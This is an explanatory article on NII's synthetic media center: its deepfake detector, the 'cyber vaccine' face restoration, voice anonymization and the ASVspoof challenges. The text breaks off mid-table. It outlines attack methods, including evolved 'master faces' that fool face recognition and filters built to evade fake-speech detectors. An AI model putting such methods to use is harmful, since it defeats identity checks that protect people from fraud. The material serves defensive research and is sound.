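# Isao Echizen and the Global Research Center for Synthetic Media at Japan's National Institute of Informatics

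## Why was the center founded, and what is it meant to do?

The Global Research Center for Synthetic Media opened in July 2021 as a unit of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute for computer science in Tokyo. Its researchers study how AI produces faces, voices and text that pass for real, and how to detect such material when people make it to deceive. Isao Echizen, an NII professor who specializes in image and video security, has directed the center since it opened, with the speech researcher Junichi Yamagishi as deputy director.

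*Synthetic media* means any AI-generated video, image, sound or text that people can mistake for the real thing, whatever its purpose. NII's announcement of the center, *AI動画・音声を研究するシンセティックメディア国際研究センターを新設* (2021), gives harmless examples such as avatars for communication and a synthetic voice that performs rakugo, a traditional form of comic storytelling. *Fake media* is a narrower term, which NII uses on the center's home page, *Global Research Center for Synthetic Media*, for synthetic media generated for an improper purpose, such as fraud or the manipulation of public opinion. Software cannot determine that purpose from the pixels. SYNTHETIQ VISION, the center's program for spotting artificial faces, detects only whether AI made a face, so people must still judge whether a clip is a scam or a film trailer.

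NII gave the center four tasks: to generate synthetic media, detect fake media, ensure the reliability of media, and help people make decisions. It included generation partly because it expected demand for high-quality synthetic media in communication and entertainment. It wanted the same researchers to build the technology and guard against its abuse.

The work began before the center existed. In 2016 Echizen and Yamagishi joined a project led by Noboru Babaguchi of Osaka University on what the group called "media clones", AI-made material that resembles the real thing. According to IEICE's *Achievement Award*, a citation from Japan's institute of electronics and communication engineers, deepfakes had not yet become a social issue. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) then funded two projects under CREST, its program for team research. Yamagishi's VoicePersonae dealt with cloning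 and protecting voices, and Echizen's CREST FakeMedia dealt with infodemics, the rapid mass spread of false or unreliable information. NII said it set up the center because these two projects were important. In *The Challenge to Generative AI* (2023), published in the institute's magazine, NII Today, Echizen said the center started with CREST money.

The center's status reflects that origin. NII classes it as a "large research project", one of three kinds of unit it sets up for planned work toward a defined goal, rather than a permanent department. Echizen and Yamagishi hold their professorships in NII's ordinary research divisions. The center is not clearly separate from Echizen's own laboratory. By August 2026, NII's news list for the center held three items: the opening of the website, a prize for Echizen and a collaboration involving his laboratory.

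According to NII's curriculum vitae, *Isao Echizen*, Echizen developed digital watermarks for images at Hitachi's Systems Development Laboratory from 1997 to 2007, then moved to NII. Watermarking hides information in a picture without visibly changing it, a technique also used in the center's best-known experiment. Echizen has since received two prizes for research that began well before the center was founded. In April 2025, Japan's science ministry gave Echizen, Yamagishi and Babaguchi its Award for Science and Technology for research on preventing fake media, which NII (2025) traced back to the 2016 project. Echizen alone received the Ichimura Prize in Science in March 2026. In NII's *Professor Isao Echizen receives the 58th Ichimura Prize in Science*, Echizen described it as recognition of all the work since 2007 and thanked the laboratory's students and staff.

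### CREST FakeMedia

The center was founded mainly to carry out the CREST FakeMedia project, and most of what Echizen's team did over the next five years followed from the project's plan. In 2020, JST received 41 proposals for a new research area on trustworthy AI and chose five. JST's review of the area, *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), lists Echizen's among them, with a budget of 321 million yen over its whole term. The partners were Babaguchi's group in Osaka and a group under Kazutoshi Sasahara, who studies social media with computational methods at what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo.

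In *インフォデミック時代におけるフェイクメディア克服の最前線*, a set of slides about the project, Echizen (2024) sorted fake media into three classes. A *media clone* comes as close as possible to the real thing without being real. *Propaganda* media is material deliberately processed to steer opinion. An *adversarial example* is an input that makes an AI system malfunction or misjudge. These classes cover more than the center's own definition. In one of Echizen's examples, from the Covid-19 pandemic, photographers used telephoto lenses, not AI, to make people look packed together. An adversarial example may look ordinary to a person, because its target is a machine.

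The team began by producing examples of synthetic media. Echizen's report for fiscal 2020 describes a method for reconstructing an image of a person's face from the name that a face recognizer outputs. According to the fiscal 2021 report, the team was by then producing cloned handwriting, body movements and faces, as well as social media posts that impersonated users by imitating their tastes. Work on propaganda took longer. The researchers had annotated more than 10,000 videos by the end of fiscal 2022. In the fiscal 2024 edition of *インフォデミックを克服するソーシャル情報基盤技術*, Echizen reported that they had identified ten communication techniques in such material and proposed a way to detect them, but had only begun preliminary work on generating propaganda.

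Echizen wanted a system that would detect whether media is fake, identify the type of fake, and present the result in a way people can understand. SYNTHETIQ VISION is the part of this work that reached companies.

The project's most unusual idea is "detoxification", in which the team tries to remove what makes a fake harmful rather than delete it, so that people can watch it as ordinary video and AI systems can learn from it. For an adversarial example, this means removing or correcting the disturbance that misleads the machine, and for a face swap, restoring the original face. Detoxification is harder to define for propaganda, because removing the slant from an edited clip requires someone to decide what the unslanted version would have been.

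The last strand was meant to help people make decisions on social media. Most of its results, largely from Sasahara's group, are measurements of how disinformation spreads. The researchers found that bots help to spread it and that YouTube has become a main battleground for it, and they described how users who voluntarily check facts behave. XFinch, an experiment to test directly whether deepfake detection works as intended, had reached only the pilot stage in fiscal 2024, with one year of the grant left.

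By February 2025, according to JST, the project had produced 49 journal papers and 123 conference papers and won 11 awards, and its researchers had secured places in four other national projects. A JST panel had judged it favorably in October 2023. JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* praised the papers, the public benchmark sets and the licensing of the detector, and asked the groups to work together more closely when putting their results to use. XFinch is that kind of work, since it joins the detector to the study of users. The praise deserves slightly less weight because Akiko Aizawa, who headed the panel, is herself an NII professor, and the twelve other assessors, though from elsewhere, were all standing advisers to the research area. No final evaluation appears to be public.

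The project appears to have ended on schedule in March 2026. JST's old project page, *Social information technologies to counter infodemics*, lists the term as December 2020 to March 2026, and Echizen's slides give the same dates. In June 2026, Echizen's curriculum vitae still listed the post of research director as current. But the CV's list of awards stops at September 2024 and omits both the ministry's award and the Ichimura Prize, so the entry is probably out of date rather than a sign of an extension. The center remained active after the grant's scheduled end. It posted news in May 2026, and Echizen now leads SYNTHETIQ X, a government-funded successor project that builds on the CREST results.

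### The Cyber Vaccine

The clearest example of detoxification is a method for undoing a face swap. A detector can flag a fake face but cannot show the original, which Chang, Nguyen and colleagues tried to recover in *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023). All four researchers, including Echizen and Yamagishi, worked at NII, and two CREST grants helped fund the study.

Their system works on a video before its owner publishes it:

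1. Software finds the face in each frame and draws a mask around it.
2. A neural network, the "vaccinator", makes tiny changes to the area outside the mask, such as the hair and background. These changes encode what the face looks like. The face itself stays untouched.
3. The owner publishes the video, and an attacker replaces the face.
4. A second network, the "neutraliser", blanks out the face region, false face included, and rebuilds the original from the information hidden around it.

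Chang and colleagues trained the pair of networks by simulating one extreme attack, erasing the face completely. Training against every known deepfake program would be slow, and new programs keep appearing. If the networks can recover a face from its surroundings alone, it should matter little what an attacker puts in its place. During training, they also shifted the mask at random, to imitate the slight misalignment that a real deepfake causes, and altered the colors.

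Training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

*L* = *L*_imp + *L*_rev + *L*_val

*L*_imp measures how much the vaccinated picture differs from the original outside the face, so a low value means viewers will not notice the vaccine. *L*_rev measures how much the rebuilt face differs from the true one. *L*_val penalizes the neutraliser for producing anything except a blank from a picture that never received the vaccine. Without this term, the network could produce a plausible face for any video, and nobody could tell whether that face was recovered or made up.

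The method performed well in the team's tests on FaceForensics++, a public set of a thousand video clips. On 200 test samples, the rebuilt faces averaged 0.99 for similarity to the true identity, where 1 is a perfect match. A version without the vaccine, which had to guess what was missing, scored 0.57. Image quality, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, averaged above 40 decibels for vaccinated videos and above 35 for restored ones, within the 30 to 50 typical of lossy compression. Simple classifiers could tell vaccinated from unvaccinated videos about 99 percent of the time.

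But the figure of 0.99 comes from comparing ways to fill in a masked face, and the results against deepfake programs were more mixed. After a classic face swap, which leaves the surroundings mostly unchanged, the method restored faces well apart from some wrong skin tones and mismatched make-up. SimSwap, a program that can swap any two faces, also changes areas outside the mask, and the method restored its output less well, especially around the eyebrows and the edge of the face. X2Face makes a person's face follow someone else's movements. The neutraliser worked when X2Face turned the head only slightly, but large changes of pose did irreversible damage because they also overwrote the area that carried the hidden information.

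The same weakness suggests that a determined attacker would crop tightly or regenerate the whole frame. Chang and colleagues tested blur, brightness, contrast and hue, and found sudden failures at extreme blur and hue. Those tests did not cover the heavy video compression that social platforms apply. The vaccine also doesn't protect photographs already online or help against fakes made without any real video. It suits a publisher who controls the original, such as a broadcaster or government press office, much better than a private person whose pictures are already in circulation.

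### Studying attacks before they occur

Echizen justifies the project's first strand, making fakes, by arguing that defenders who wait for an attack start too late. In the NII Today profile, he said "the ability to think of new threats that have not appeared yet" is vital to security. He had worked this way for years. In 2018, he showed that image processing could extract fingerprints from photographs of people making a peace sign three meters from the camera. Nobody had reported such a theft, but sharper cameras had made one possible.

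Echizen's main example is the "master face." A face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts a person whose list is close enough to one on file. These lists are not evenly spread, and where many cluster together, a single artificial face can be close enough to match several people, like a master key. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, including Echizen and Yamagishi, searched for such faces with a method called latent variable evolution. The program generates faces, scores each by how well it matches the people on file, adjusts the generator's input toward the better ones and repeats. The resulting faces generally still fooled the system when the researchers simulated an impostor presenting them, so the team called master faces an actual threat.

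This work helps defenders. Echizen notes in his slides that ordinary fake-face detectors can recognize a master face, so putting one in front of the recognizer could help block the attack. A follow-up study on finger veins, which some cash machines use to identify customers, gave banks more specific guidance. An artificial "master vein" fooled an older system with hand-designed features, but systems built on neural networks resisted it better.

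The objection to publishing an attack method is that thieves can use it without having to find it themselves, while institutions are slow to replace their equipment. Echizen's team had itself helped spread the idea of master faces. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Yamagishi, Echizen and Marcel, 2020) demonstrated such faces. But withholding the second NII paper would have hidden very little, because another team had published on the attack a month earlier, in August 2021. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) reported that fewer than ten master faces could match over 40 percent of the identities in a standard photo collection, on three leading recognition systems. In September 2023, NII Today reported that no real attack with a master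 face was known. That is consistent with Echizen's view that the defenders are ahead, and equally with the possibility that criminals have easier methods.

The record of the 2016 project supports Echizen more strongly. He says deepfakes began to cause trouble around 2017, and in 2018 he, Yamagishi and two colleagues published what NII calls the world's first AI method for detecting fake faces. They are unlikely to have published so quickly if they had waited for the first scandal before starting work.

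Echizen concedes part of the objection. He warns in his slides that publishing a detector's training data and benchmarks may help others make disinformation that evades it, yet in the same slides he presents the project's policy of actively releasing its papers, programs and datasets. He did not resolve the conflict, since the public also needs some way to check automatic moderation. The conflict is more serious for the impersonating posts and the planned propaganda generator than for master faces, because the maker of a face recognition system can repair it once researchers have shown the flaw, but there is no comparable repair for a reader deceived by a well-made post.

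## How does the center's deepfake detector work, and who uses it?

NII released its deepfake detector SYNTHETIQ VISION in September 2021, two months after the center opened, and licenses it to companies. A customer's software sends a video over the internet to a server running the program and gets back a score and a marked copy of the video.

A diagram in NII Today shows how the system processes a video. An administrator first creates an account for the customer and issues a token, which works like a password. The customer's software uploads the video with that token. The server saves the file and adds the job to a queue, so it can accept the next upload without waiting for a result. A second program takes each video from the queue, locates the faces and runs a neural network on them to produce the score. It stores the score in a database and draws a frame around each face in a copy of the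 video, green for real and red for fake. The customer's software then downloads the score and the copy.

Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen (2024), in *Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection*, write out the decision for their research models. A picture *I* counts as fake if

σ(*F*(*B*(*I*))) ≥ τ

and as real otherwise. *B* is the "backbone", a large network that turns the picture into a list of numbers describing it. *F* reduces the list to a single value, σ squeezes that value into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the cutoff. It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that the face is fake. But when the team calculated cutoffs for a dozen models, they ranged from 0.07 to 0.9999, so a score means little without the cutoff for that particular model.

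Because of how it is trained, the program cannot show how it reached a result. Developers give the network many faces labeled real or fake and adjust it until it separates the two. They don't write rules such as "check the shadow under the nose", so the program has none to show the user. On a 2025 poster, Echizen's team wrote only that the model relies on artifacts, which are small flaws typical of fake images.

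Researchers can, however, map which parts of a picture most influenced the score. In one example the map highlighted the areas around the eyes and mouth, but Yamagishi told NII Today that in another photo it might be the chin, and that the highlighted areas "will not necessarily be useful to a human". In the 2024 study, the best model concentrated on the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth, where people also look for mistakes. That overlap is reassuring, but the map doesn't show what the model detected in those areas. A bright patch over the left eye could mean a false reflection, a blurred edge or a trace of video compression, so a bank clerk looking at the eye wouldn't know which flaw to check for.

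The maps can also mislead researchers. Nguyen and colleagues saw that their model focused on the middle of the face even in unfamiliar fakes, and thought this explained why it missed pictures from Repaint-LDM, where the change was in the hair. But the model caught 73 percent of the Repaint-LDM fakes, compared with only 53 percent of those from a related program, Repaint-P2.

### From MesoNet to vision transformers

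NII cited three of its own models as the research behind the program in the 2021 release that introduced it, *AIにより生成されたフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム SYNTHETIQ*. MesoNet, from 2018, is a compact detection network. Capsule-Forensics, from 2019, uses "capsules", small groups of neurons that track how the parts of an object fit together. The third model, also from 2019, judges whether a face is fake and marks the altered area at the same time. NII gave no accuracy figures for the models in the release and did not specify which one the service used.

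By 2024 the team was testing vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts a picture into patches and compares each patch with all the others. Convolutional networks, long the standard in this field, build up their analysis from small neighboring areas. Training a large vision transformer from scratch takes more computing power than most laboratories have, so Nguyen and colleagues adapted models that others had trained on general pictures. These included Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and EVA-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images.

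The team retrained the last layers, or "blocks", of each model on 100,000 pictures of faces, 44,037 of them real. Most of the pictures came from public collections such as FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, and some of the fakes came from GANs, an older type of image generator. The first test used 21,000 other pictures from the same sources. The second used 4,500 pictures, including 3,600 fakes made with diffusion, a newer technique that wasn't used for any of the fakes in the training set.

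DINOv2 did best on both, with an accuracy of 94.38 percent on the familiar kinds of fake and 72.84 percent on the diffusion fakes. A program that called every picture fake would have scored 80 percent on the diffusion set, so the equal error rate is a fairer measure than accuracy. This is the error rate at the cutoff where the share of real faces a detector wrongly flags equals the share of fake faces it misses. A perfect detector scores 0, and random guessing scores 50 percent.

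| Model | Type | Blocks retrained | Equal error rate, familiar fakes | Equal error rate, diffusion fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | Convolutional | 1 | 15.05% | 39.58% |
| EVA-CLIP | Transformer, captions | 1 | 11.77% | 45.20% |
| MAE | Transformer, no labels | 15 | 6.88% | 37.56% |
| DINOv2 | Transformer, no labels | 1 | 11.32% | 36.28% |
| DINOv2 | Transformer, no labels | 11 | 5.63% | 27.61% |

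With one block retrained, DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP performed almost equally well on familiar fakes. DINOv2 pulled ahead when the team retrained 11 of its 24 blocks, but they did not do the same for EVA-CLIP. DINOv2's lead on unfamiliar fakes is better evidence in its favor. MAE nearly matched DINOv2 on familiar fakes but did little better than the old convolutional network on new ones, so choosing a detector by its published score is risky. Even the results on diffusion fakes are somewhat generous, because the team set the cutoffs using a separate batch of diffusion fakes, and a company facing a new generator for the first time would have no such batch.

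Echizen reported higher figures for fiscal 2024, from tests on the TSUBAME supercomputer with more than ten datasets. DINOv2 reached 96 percent accuracy with an equal error rate of 4 percent, while EVA-CLIP reached 93 percent accuracy with an equal error rate of 7 percent. Both models are transformers, so the result favors one way of training transformers over another. Echizen presented it as a victory over conventional convolutional networks, but the 2024 paper correctly lists EVA-CLIP as a transformer.

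Echizen expected the findings to help improve detection services already in use, and noted that DINOv2's license permits commercial use. NII does not appear to have announced whether SYNTHETIQ VISION now uses DINOv2. Nvidia's commercial detector combines DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia brings synthetic video detection to enterprise AI platform*.

### How the detector reached companies

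Echizen's team built the detection model and also wrote the software that registers users, receives videos and displays results. Research groups usually publish only the model and leave others to turn it into a product. Echizen told NII Today that even good core technology would go unused "if we didn't go to these lengths," and he thought the field was moving too fast to hand the rest to somebody else. Few Japanese companies could have built a detector from scratch, because it takes a huge collection of real and fake images, a large network and expensive servers to train it. Echizen also wanted a Japanese detector for strategic reasons, since a foreign supplier could withdraw its service or cut back its functions at any time.

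The first known customer was CyberAgent, a large digital advertising company in Tokyo. It makes official 3D doubles of celebrities that advertisers can hire for commercials and events. NII announced in January 2023 that CyberAgent would use the program to detect deepfakes of these celebrities (*AIが生成したフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」をタレントのDeepfake映像検知に採用*, 2023). According to NII's own survey, this was the first live service in Japan to use automatic detection of fake faces.

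Echizen said in 2023 that companies approaching NII asked most often about eKYC, the online identity checks that banks and other firms run on new customers. In a typical check, the applicant photographs an identity document and their own face, and a fraudster may submit an artificial face instead. NII cited the spread of eKYC as a reason for seeking a commercial partner that May in *国立情報学研究所によるフェイク顔映像の真贋自動判定プログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」のライセンス事業者を募集* (2023). The partner would adapt SYNTHETIQ VISION, sublicense it to firms that run checking services, support those firms and find new customers. It would also pass suggestions for improvement back to the center.

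NII's *STNTHETIQ VISIONのライセンス事業を行う事業者の提案 提案要領* (2023) lists the license conditions. Only private companies incorporated in Japan could apply, and NII expected to choose a small number. It offered a paid, non-exclusive license to the software and a patent, along with help installing the software. Licensees could get the source code and change it, but NII reserved the right to limit who saw the code and how they used it.

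JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (July 2026) contradicts these terms by calling the program open source and free to use, though it also mentions that NII has licensed it since 2023. NII may have relaxed its terms since then, but there is no visible announcement of a change. More likely, JStories confused the program with the research code that Echizen's group releases openly. A company that wants to use SYNTHETIQ VISION should expect to sign a contract and pay.

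It is harder to establish who has signed a license. In *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025), the funding agency JST reported that "several companies" took licenses in 2023, and NII Yamagishi Lab's *About the project* also mentions several in Japan. Neither gives the number, and CyberAgent is the only licensee that JST names. NII (2025) still used CyberAgent as its example in a brochure for industry, more than two years after the company adopted the detector. Neither a list of current licensees nor the name of any partner chosen through the 2023 call appears to be public. There is also no public evidence that the program is widely used in eKYC, where NII saw the most demand, though banks may prefer not to reveal which detector they use because that would help fraudsters prepare. The program's other known use is in the platform against disinformation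 that Fujitsu is building with NII and other partners.

### Accuracy and false alarms

Echizen's team reported on the 2025 poster that the program was over 90 percent accurate on their own evaluation data, but they did not give separate figures for real and fake faces. That breakdown matters for identity checks because nearly all applicants are honest.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account and 10 of them, or 1 in 1,000, submit a fake face. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time on both real and fake faces, it catches 9 of the 10 fakes. It also flags 999 of the 9,990 honest applicants. That makes 111 false alarms for every fake it catches. In general,

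false alarms per fake caught = (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *c*)

where *p* is the share of applicants who submit a fake, *f* is the share of real faces the detector flags, and *c* is the share of fakes it catches. The same detector is far more useful to a company that examines only suspicious clips. If half of those are fake, it gives one false alarm for every nine fakes it catches.

A bank can reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff, but this lets more fakes through. It could also have staff review flagged applicants, which in this example would mean about a thousand extra reviews to find nine fakes. That may still be worthwhile if each fraud is costly, but the bank could not let the detector reject people by itself.

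The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the footage. In the 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues, the best model correctly passed 99.86 percent of the real faces from VoxCeleb2, a collection of videos of people speaking, but only 67.5 percent of those from a Google dataset. If 1 face in 1,000 were fake and the model caught 90 percent of fakes, it would raise fewer than two false alarms per fake caught at the first rate and about 360 at the second. A bank would therefore need to test the program on pictures from its own application process. The team suspected that poor picture quality was part of the problem, since it can destroy the artifacts a detector depends on. NII trains its detector on videos of varying quality and promises "a certain degree" of reliability on compressed ones.

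False alarms are a common weakness of such tools. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Together the tools labeled 13.33 percent of authentic images as AI-made, and the worst mislabeled 40 percent.

### Performance on real-world fakes

Tests on laboratory collections may also overstate how many fakes a detector will catch. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that circulated in 2024. Users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged it as possibly fake. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

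The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Open-source detectors' AUC was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older test sets. JStories describes these as losses of accuracy, which understates them, because a detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC is guessing. The video figure may be a little too high, since the paper's individual results average a fall of about 41 percent. The three video models' AUCs fell to 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50.

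Commercial detectors did better, with the best reaching an accuracy of 78 percent on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained human analysts reach at least 90 percent. The analysts could also find the original footage and show what someone had changed, which a neural network's score cannot do.

SYNTHETIQ VISION was not among the detectors the team named, so its performance on this material is unknown. There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because NII's researchers trained and tested their 2024 models on FaceForensics++, a dataset that Chandra and colleagues single out as outdated. However, the collection is harder than an ordinary stream of videos, because people tended to send TrueMedia.org the cases they could not judge for themselves. It is also very different from the pictures in an identity check.

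Accuracy was 31 percent lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, partly because most detectors assume that a video is either all real or all fake. NII's program, SYNTHETIQ VISION, marks individual faces, which should help because it can at least give different results for different faces in the same video. But a detector that checks only faces will miss a fake background behind a real politician.

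According to JStories, NII's researchers say a model can begin to detect kinds of fakes that weren't in its training data if it learns from real human data and the output of thousands of generators. There is some evidence for this. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on part of their collection, the best video model rose to 75 percent accuracy, close to the best commercial product. They concluded that the commercial advantage may come mainly from better training data. But this shows that new examples help with similar fakes, which is a weaker claim than NII's. The 2024 study by Echizen's team is a closer test, and the best model's error rate there was nearly five times as high on the diffusion fakes as on the familiar kinds. Training on thousands of generators instead of a couple of dozen methods might narrow that gap, but NII has not yet published a result for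 SYNTHETIQ VISION that would show whether it does.

In the meantime, the program needs regular retraining, and whoever runs it has to keep collecting new fakes. A project report from Japan's communications ministry (総務省) similarly describes existing tools as unable to handle the variety of deepfakes from the latest generators. It proposes using suspicious material sent in by the public to produce new training data.

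According to JStories, a June 2026 update enabled the program to also recognize AI-made pictures of disasters, such as floods, fires and collapsed buildings, and moved it to the cloud so that it could check large numbers of images quickly. NII does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, but the wider range is plausible because the 2025 poster, which limited the program to faces, mentioned that other images might follow. It would also meet a need. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) argues that the field has concentrated on people and neglected places.

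The network's accuracy on faces may not carry over to images such as a flooded street, which has no eyes or mouth to examine. The article gives no accuracy figure for the new function. Echizen has worked on the same problem as a co-author of Phan's *Forged Calamity* (2026), a benchmark for detecting synthetic disaster imagery.

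## How international is the center's work?

The center's Japanese name includes the word "international", and its two leaders work with people across Europe, Asia and North America. But most of these collaborations are through Yamagishi's or Echizen's own laboratory, and the most important ones began before the center did. No agreement between the center itself and a foreign institution appears to be public.

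### Cloning and protecting voices

The clearest case of a jointly funded project is VoicePersonae, which NII worked on with Avignon University and EURECOM, a French research institute for digital technology, from 2018 to 2023. Yamagishi led the Japanese side with CREST funding. The French research agency (ANR) contributed 495,760 euros over 60 months from January 2019, according to its *Speaker identity cloning and protection*, with Jean-François Bonastre of Avignon as coordinator.

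Engineers can use a speaker recognizer, software that identifies people by voice, to train a voice generator to copy someone more closely, and closer copies fool the recognizer more easily. Some people also don't want software to identify them. The partners therefore studied copying, recognizing and hiding voices together. According to NII Yamagishi Lab, NII worked mainly on modeling voices and extending the methods to other kinds of data, EURECOM on securing voice recognition, and Avignon on anonymity. The extension to faces produced two of the three models behind SYNTHETIQ VISION. The third, MesoNet, had French co-authors.

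In 2019, Yamagishi, Echizen and the French partners published a method for anonymizing speech. It splits a recording into the intonation, the speech sounds and a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. It then averages that list with the lists of several other speakers and rebuilds the recording with the same words in a voice that belongs to no real person.

It was unclear how to judge such a method, because nobody had properly defined an anonymous voice. Members of VoicePersonae and of COMPRISE, a European Union project, spent six months on the question and agreed on four conditions, which VoicePersonae's *Highlights of main outcomes* sets out:

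- The altered speech must still work for whatever the user wants to do with it.
- Ordinary speaker recognition must fail to identify the person.
- An attacker must not be able to recover the identity, however much the attacker knows.
- Listeners must still be able to tell the speakers in a conversation apart.

In 2020 the partners ran a challenge in which more than ten universities, companies and institutes compared their methods. All the methods made speakers much harder to identify, but they also made the speech less useful for other tasks.

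Personalia, the follow-on to VoicePersonae, was a domestic project. JST gave Yamagishi a grant for fiscal 2024 and 2025 to combine the countermeasures from VoicePersonae and get more Japanese companies to use them. NII Yamagishi Lab's description lists no French partner. Yamagishi's team used the grant to train large speech models on more than 18,000 hours of synthetic speech and 56,000 hours of human speech, in over 100 languages. NII continued to work with EURECOM through ASVspoof.

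### A common test for synthetic speech

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors of synthetic speech. The name combines "automatic speaker verification" (checking a person's identity by voice) with "spoofing" (fooling such a check). The organizers give all entrants the same recordings to train on. Each entrant's program then scores a separate set, and the organizers work out the errors. If each laboratory tested its detector on its own recordings instead, nobody could tell whether a low error rate reflected a good detector or easy fakes.

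The series grew out of a 2013 conference session and held its first challenge in 2015, six years before the center opened. NII's Yamagishi has been one of the organizers throughout. The organizers built the 2019 dataset with Google, the Japanese telecom company NTT, the German AI research center DFKI and others. Yamagishi reported 600,000 downloads of the dataset in lecture slides from 2025. A speaker recognition system scored one of the dataset's synthetic voices as more like the real speaker than the speaker's own recordings. For the 2021 edition, the organizers sent speech over internet phone connections between Asia and Europe and added more than 100 unfamiliar ways of making fakes. The newest fakes were the hardest to detect, and Yamagishi suspected that detectors had become too specialized to the 2019 data.

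ASVspoof is the most international activity connected to the center, but NII is only one member of the group. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the latest evaluation, has eleven authors, three of whom work at NII. The others are at EURECOM, Microsoft in Spain, universities in Finland and Hong Kong, an institute in India, and companies in the United States and Singapore. Researchers at 14 institutions in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany, Finland and the United States contributed to the fake speech used in the evaluation.

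Earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions. ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, has nearly 2,000 people reading audiobooks aloud on their own equipment. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how the organizers made the fakes unusually hard to catch:

1. They divided the speakers into three groups. One team of contributors built voice generators from the first group, and the organizers trained trial detectors on the resulting fakes.
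2. A second team built generators from the second group and adjusted them, using the trial detectors to check how well the fakes worked.
3. That team then cloned voices from the third group for the final test. The organizers put some of these fakes through additional filters, one designed to fool fake-speech detectors and another to fool speaker recognizers.

The final test for detectors had 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings. The fakes came from 16 methods that didn't appear in the training data, and seven of those used the filters.

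Fifty-three teams took part. Two established detectors that the organizers entered for comparison had equal error rates of 29 and 36 percent. The best team using only the supplied data reached 8.61 percent, and the best team that could also use models already trained on huge outside collections of speech reached 2.59 percent. For teams limited to the supplied data, the hardest fakes to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, rather than from the latest generators.

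The official ranking used a cost instead of the equal error rate:

cost = 1.9 × *r* + *a*

where *r* is the share of genuine recordings a detector rejects and *a* is the share of fakes it accepts. The organizers assumed that 5 percent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, which gives a weight of 19/10, or 1.9.

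The winning system's error measure was only 0.075 at its best possible cutoff, but 1.0 at the cutoff the organizers had fixed in advance, which was about −0.64. The system scored every recording between 0 and 1, so at that fixed cutoff it accepted them all, including the fakes. A simple conversion of the scores largely fixes this, so the system could tell real from fake quite well. Without this conversion, a bank using the standard cutoff would have had no protection.

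The detectors' weaker performance on other recordings is harder to fix. Four of the five best teams let the organizers test their systems on older ASVspoof data and on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. The systems' error rates were between 3 and 5 percent on ASVspoof 5 but between 10 and 27 percent on the other collections, with one exception at 6.85 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that detectors still overfit to their training data. ASVspoof has also used only English, and detectors may do worse in languages they weren't trained on, which matters because the center's licensees are Japanese.

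Scores on ASVspoof 5 have since improved a great deal. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper from November, reports an equal error rate of 0.14 percent, less than one-eighteenth of the lowest rate in the challenge. This suggests that the 2024 fakes are no longer hard for the best detectors. It is weaker evidence about other fakes, since the challenge's leaders did much worse on other collections.

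According to a companion paper on the database, also called *ASVspoof 5* (2026), all the resources are now free to download except the protocols and tools for making the fakes. That is a sensible compromise on the problem Echizen raised about publishing data that may help attackers, because laboratories can still compare their detectors.

### Fake disasters

*Forged Calamity*, the June 2026 benchmark for synthetic disaster images, is a collaboration among individual researchers. Ten of its twelve authors work in Ho Chi Minh City, one works at the University of Dayton in Ohio, and Echizen is the only one from NII. Vietnam National University paid for the research, and Japanese grants supported Echizen.

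Phan and colleagues collected 1,500 real photographs each of fires, earthquakes, floods and thunderstorms. To make the fakes, they used one AI model to write detailed descriptions of disaster scenes and another to shorten these into prompts. They gave the prompts to four image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and XL, and PixArt. Each generator made 1,500 pictures per type of disaster, for a total of 24,000 fakes.

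The team then trained detectors only on earthquake pictures, using real photographs and fakes from Stable Diffusion (SD) 1.5, and tested them on everything else. The detectors were six general image classifiers and seven programs designed to detect fakes. The table gives the percentage of pictures that five of them classified correctly.

| Detector | Real thunderstorms | Fake thunderstorms, SD 1.5 | Fake thunderstorms, PixArt | Fake fires, SD 2.0 |
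|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (general) | 100.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| DINOv2 (general) | 95.1 | 57.6 | 0.8 | 19.9 |
| ViT (general) | 70.4 | 95.3 | 12.8 | 94.1 |
| RINE (fake detector) | 52.1 | 96.9 | 67.2 | 56.3 |
| ADOF (fake detector) | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 5.3 |

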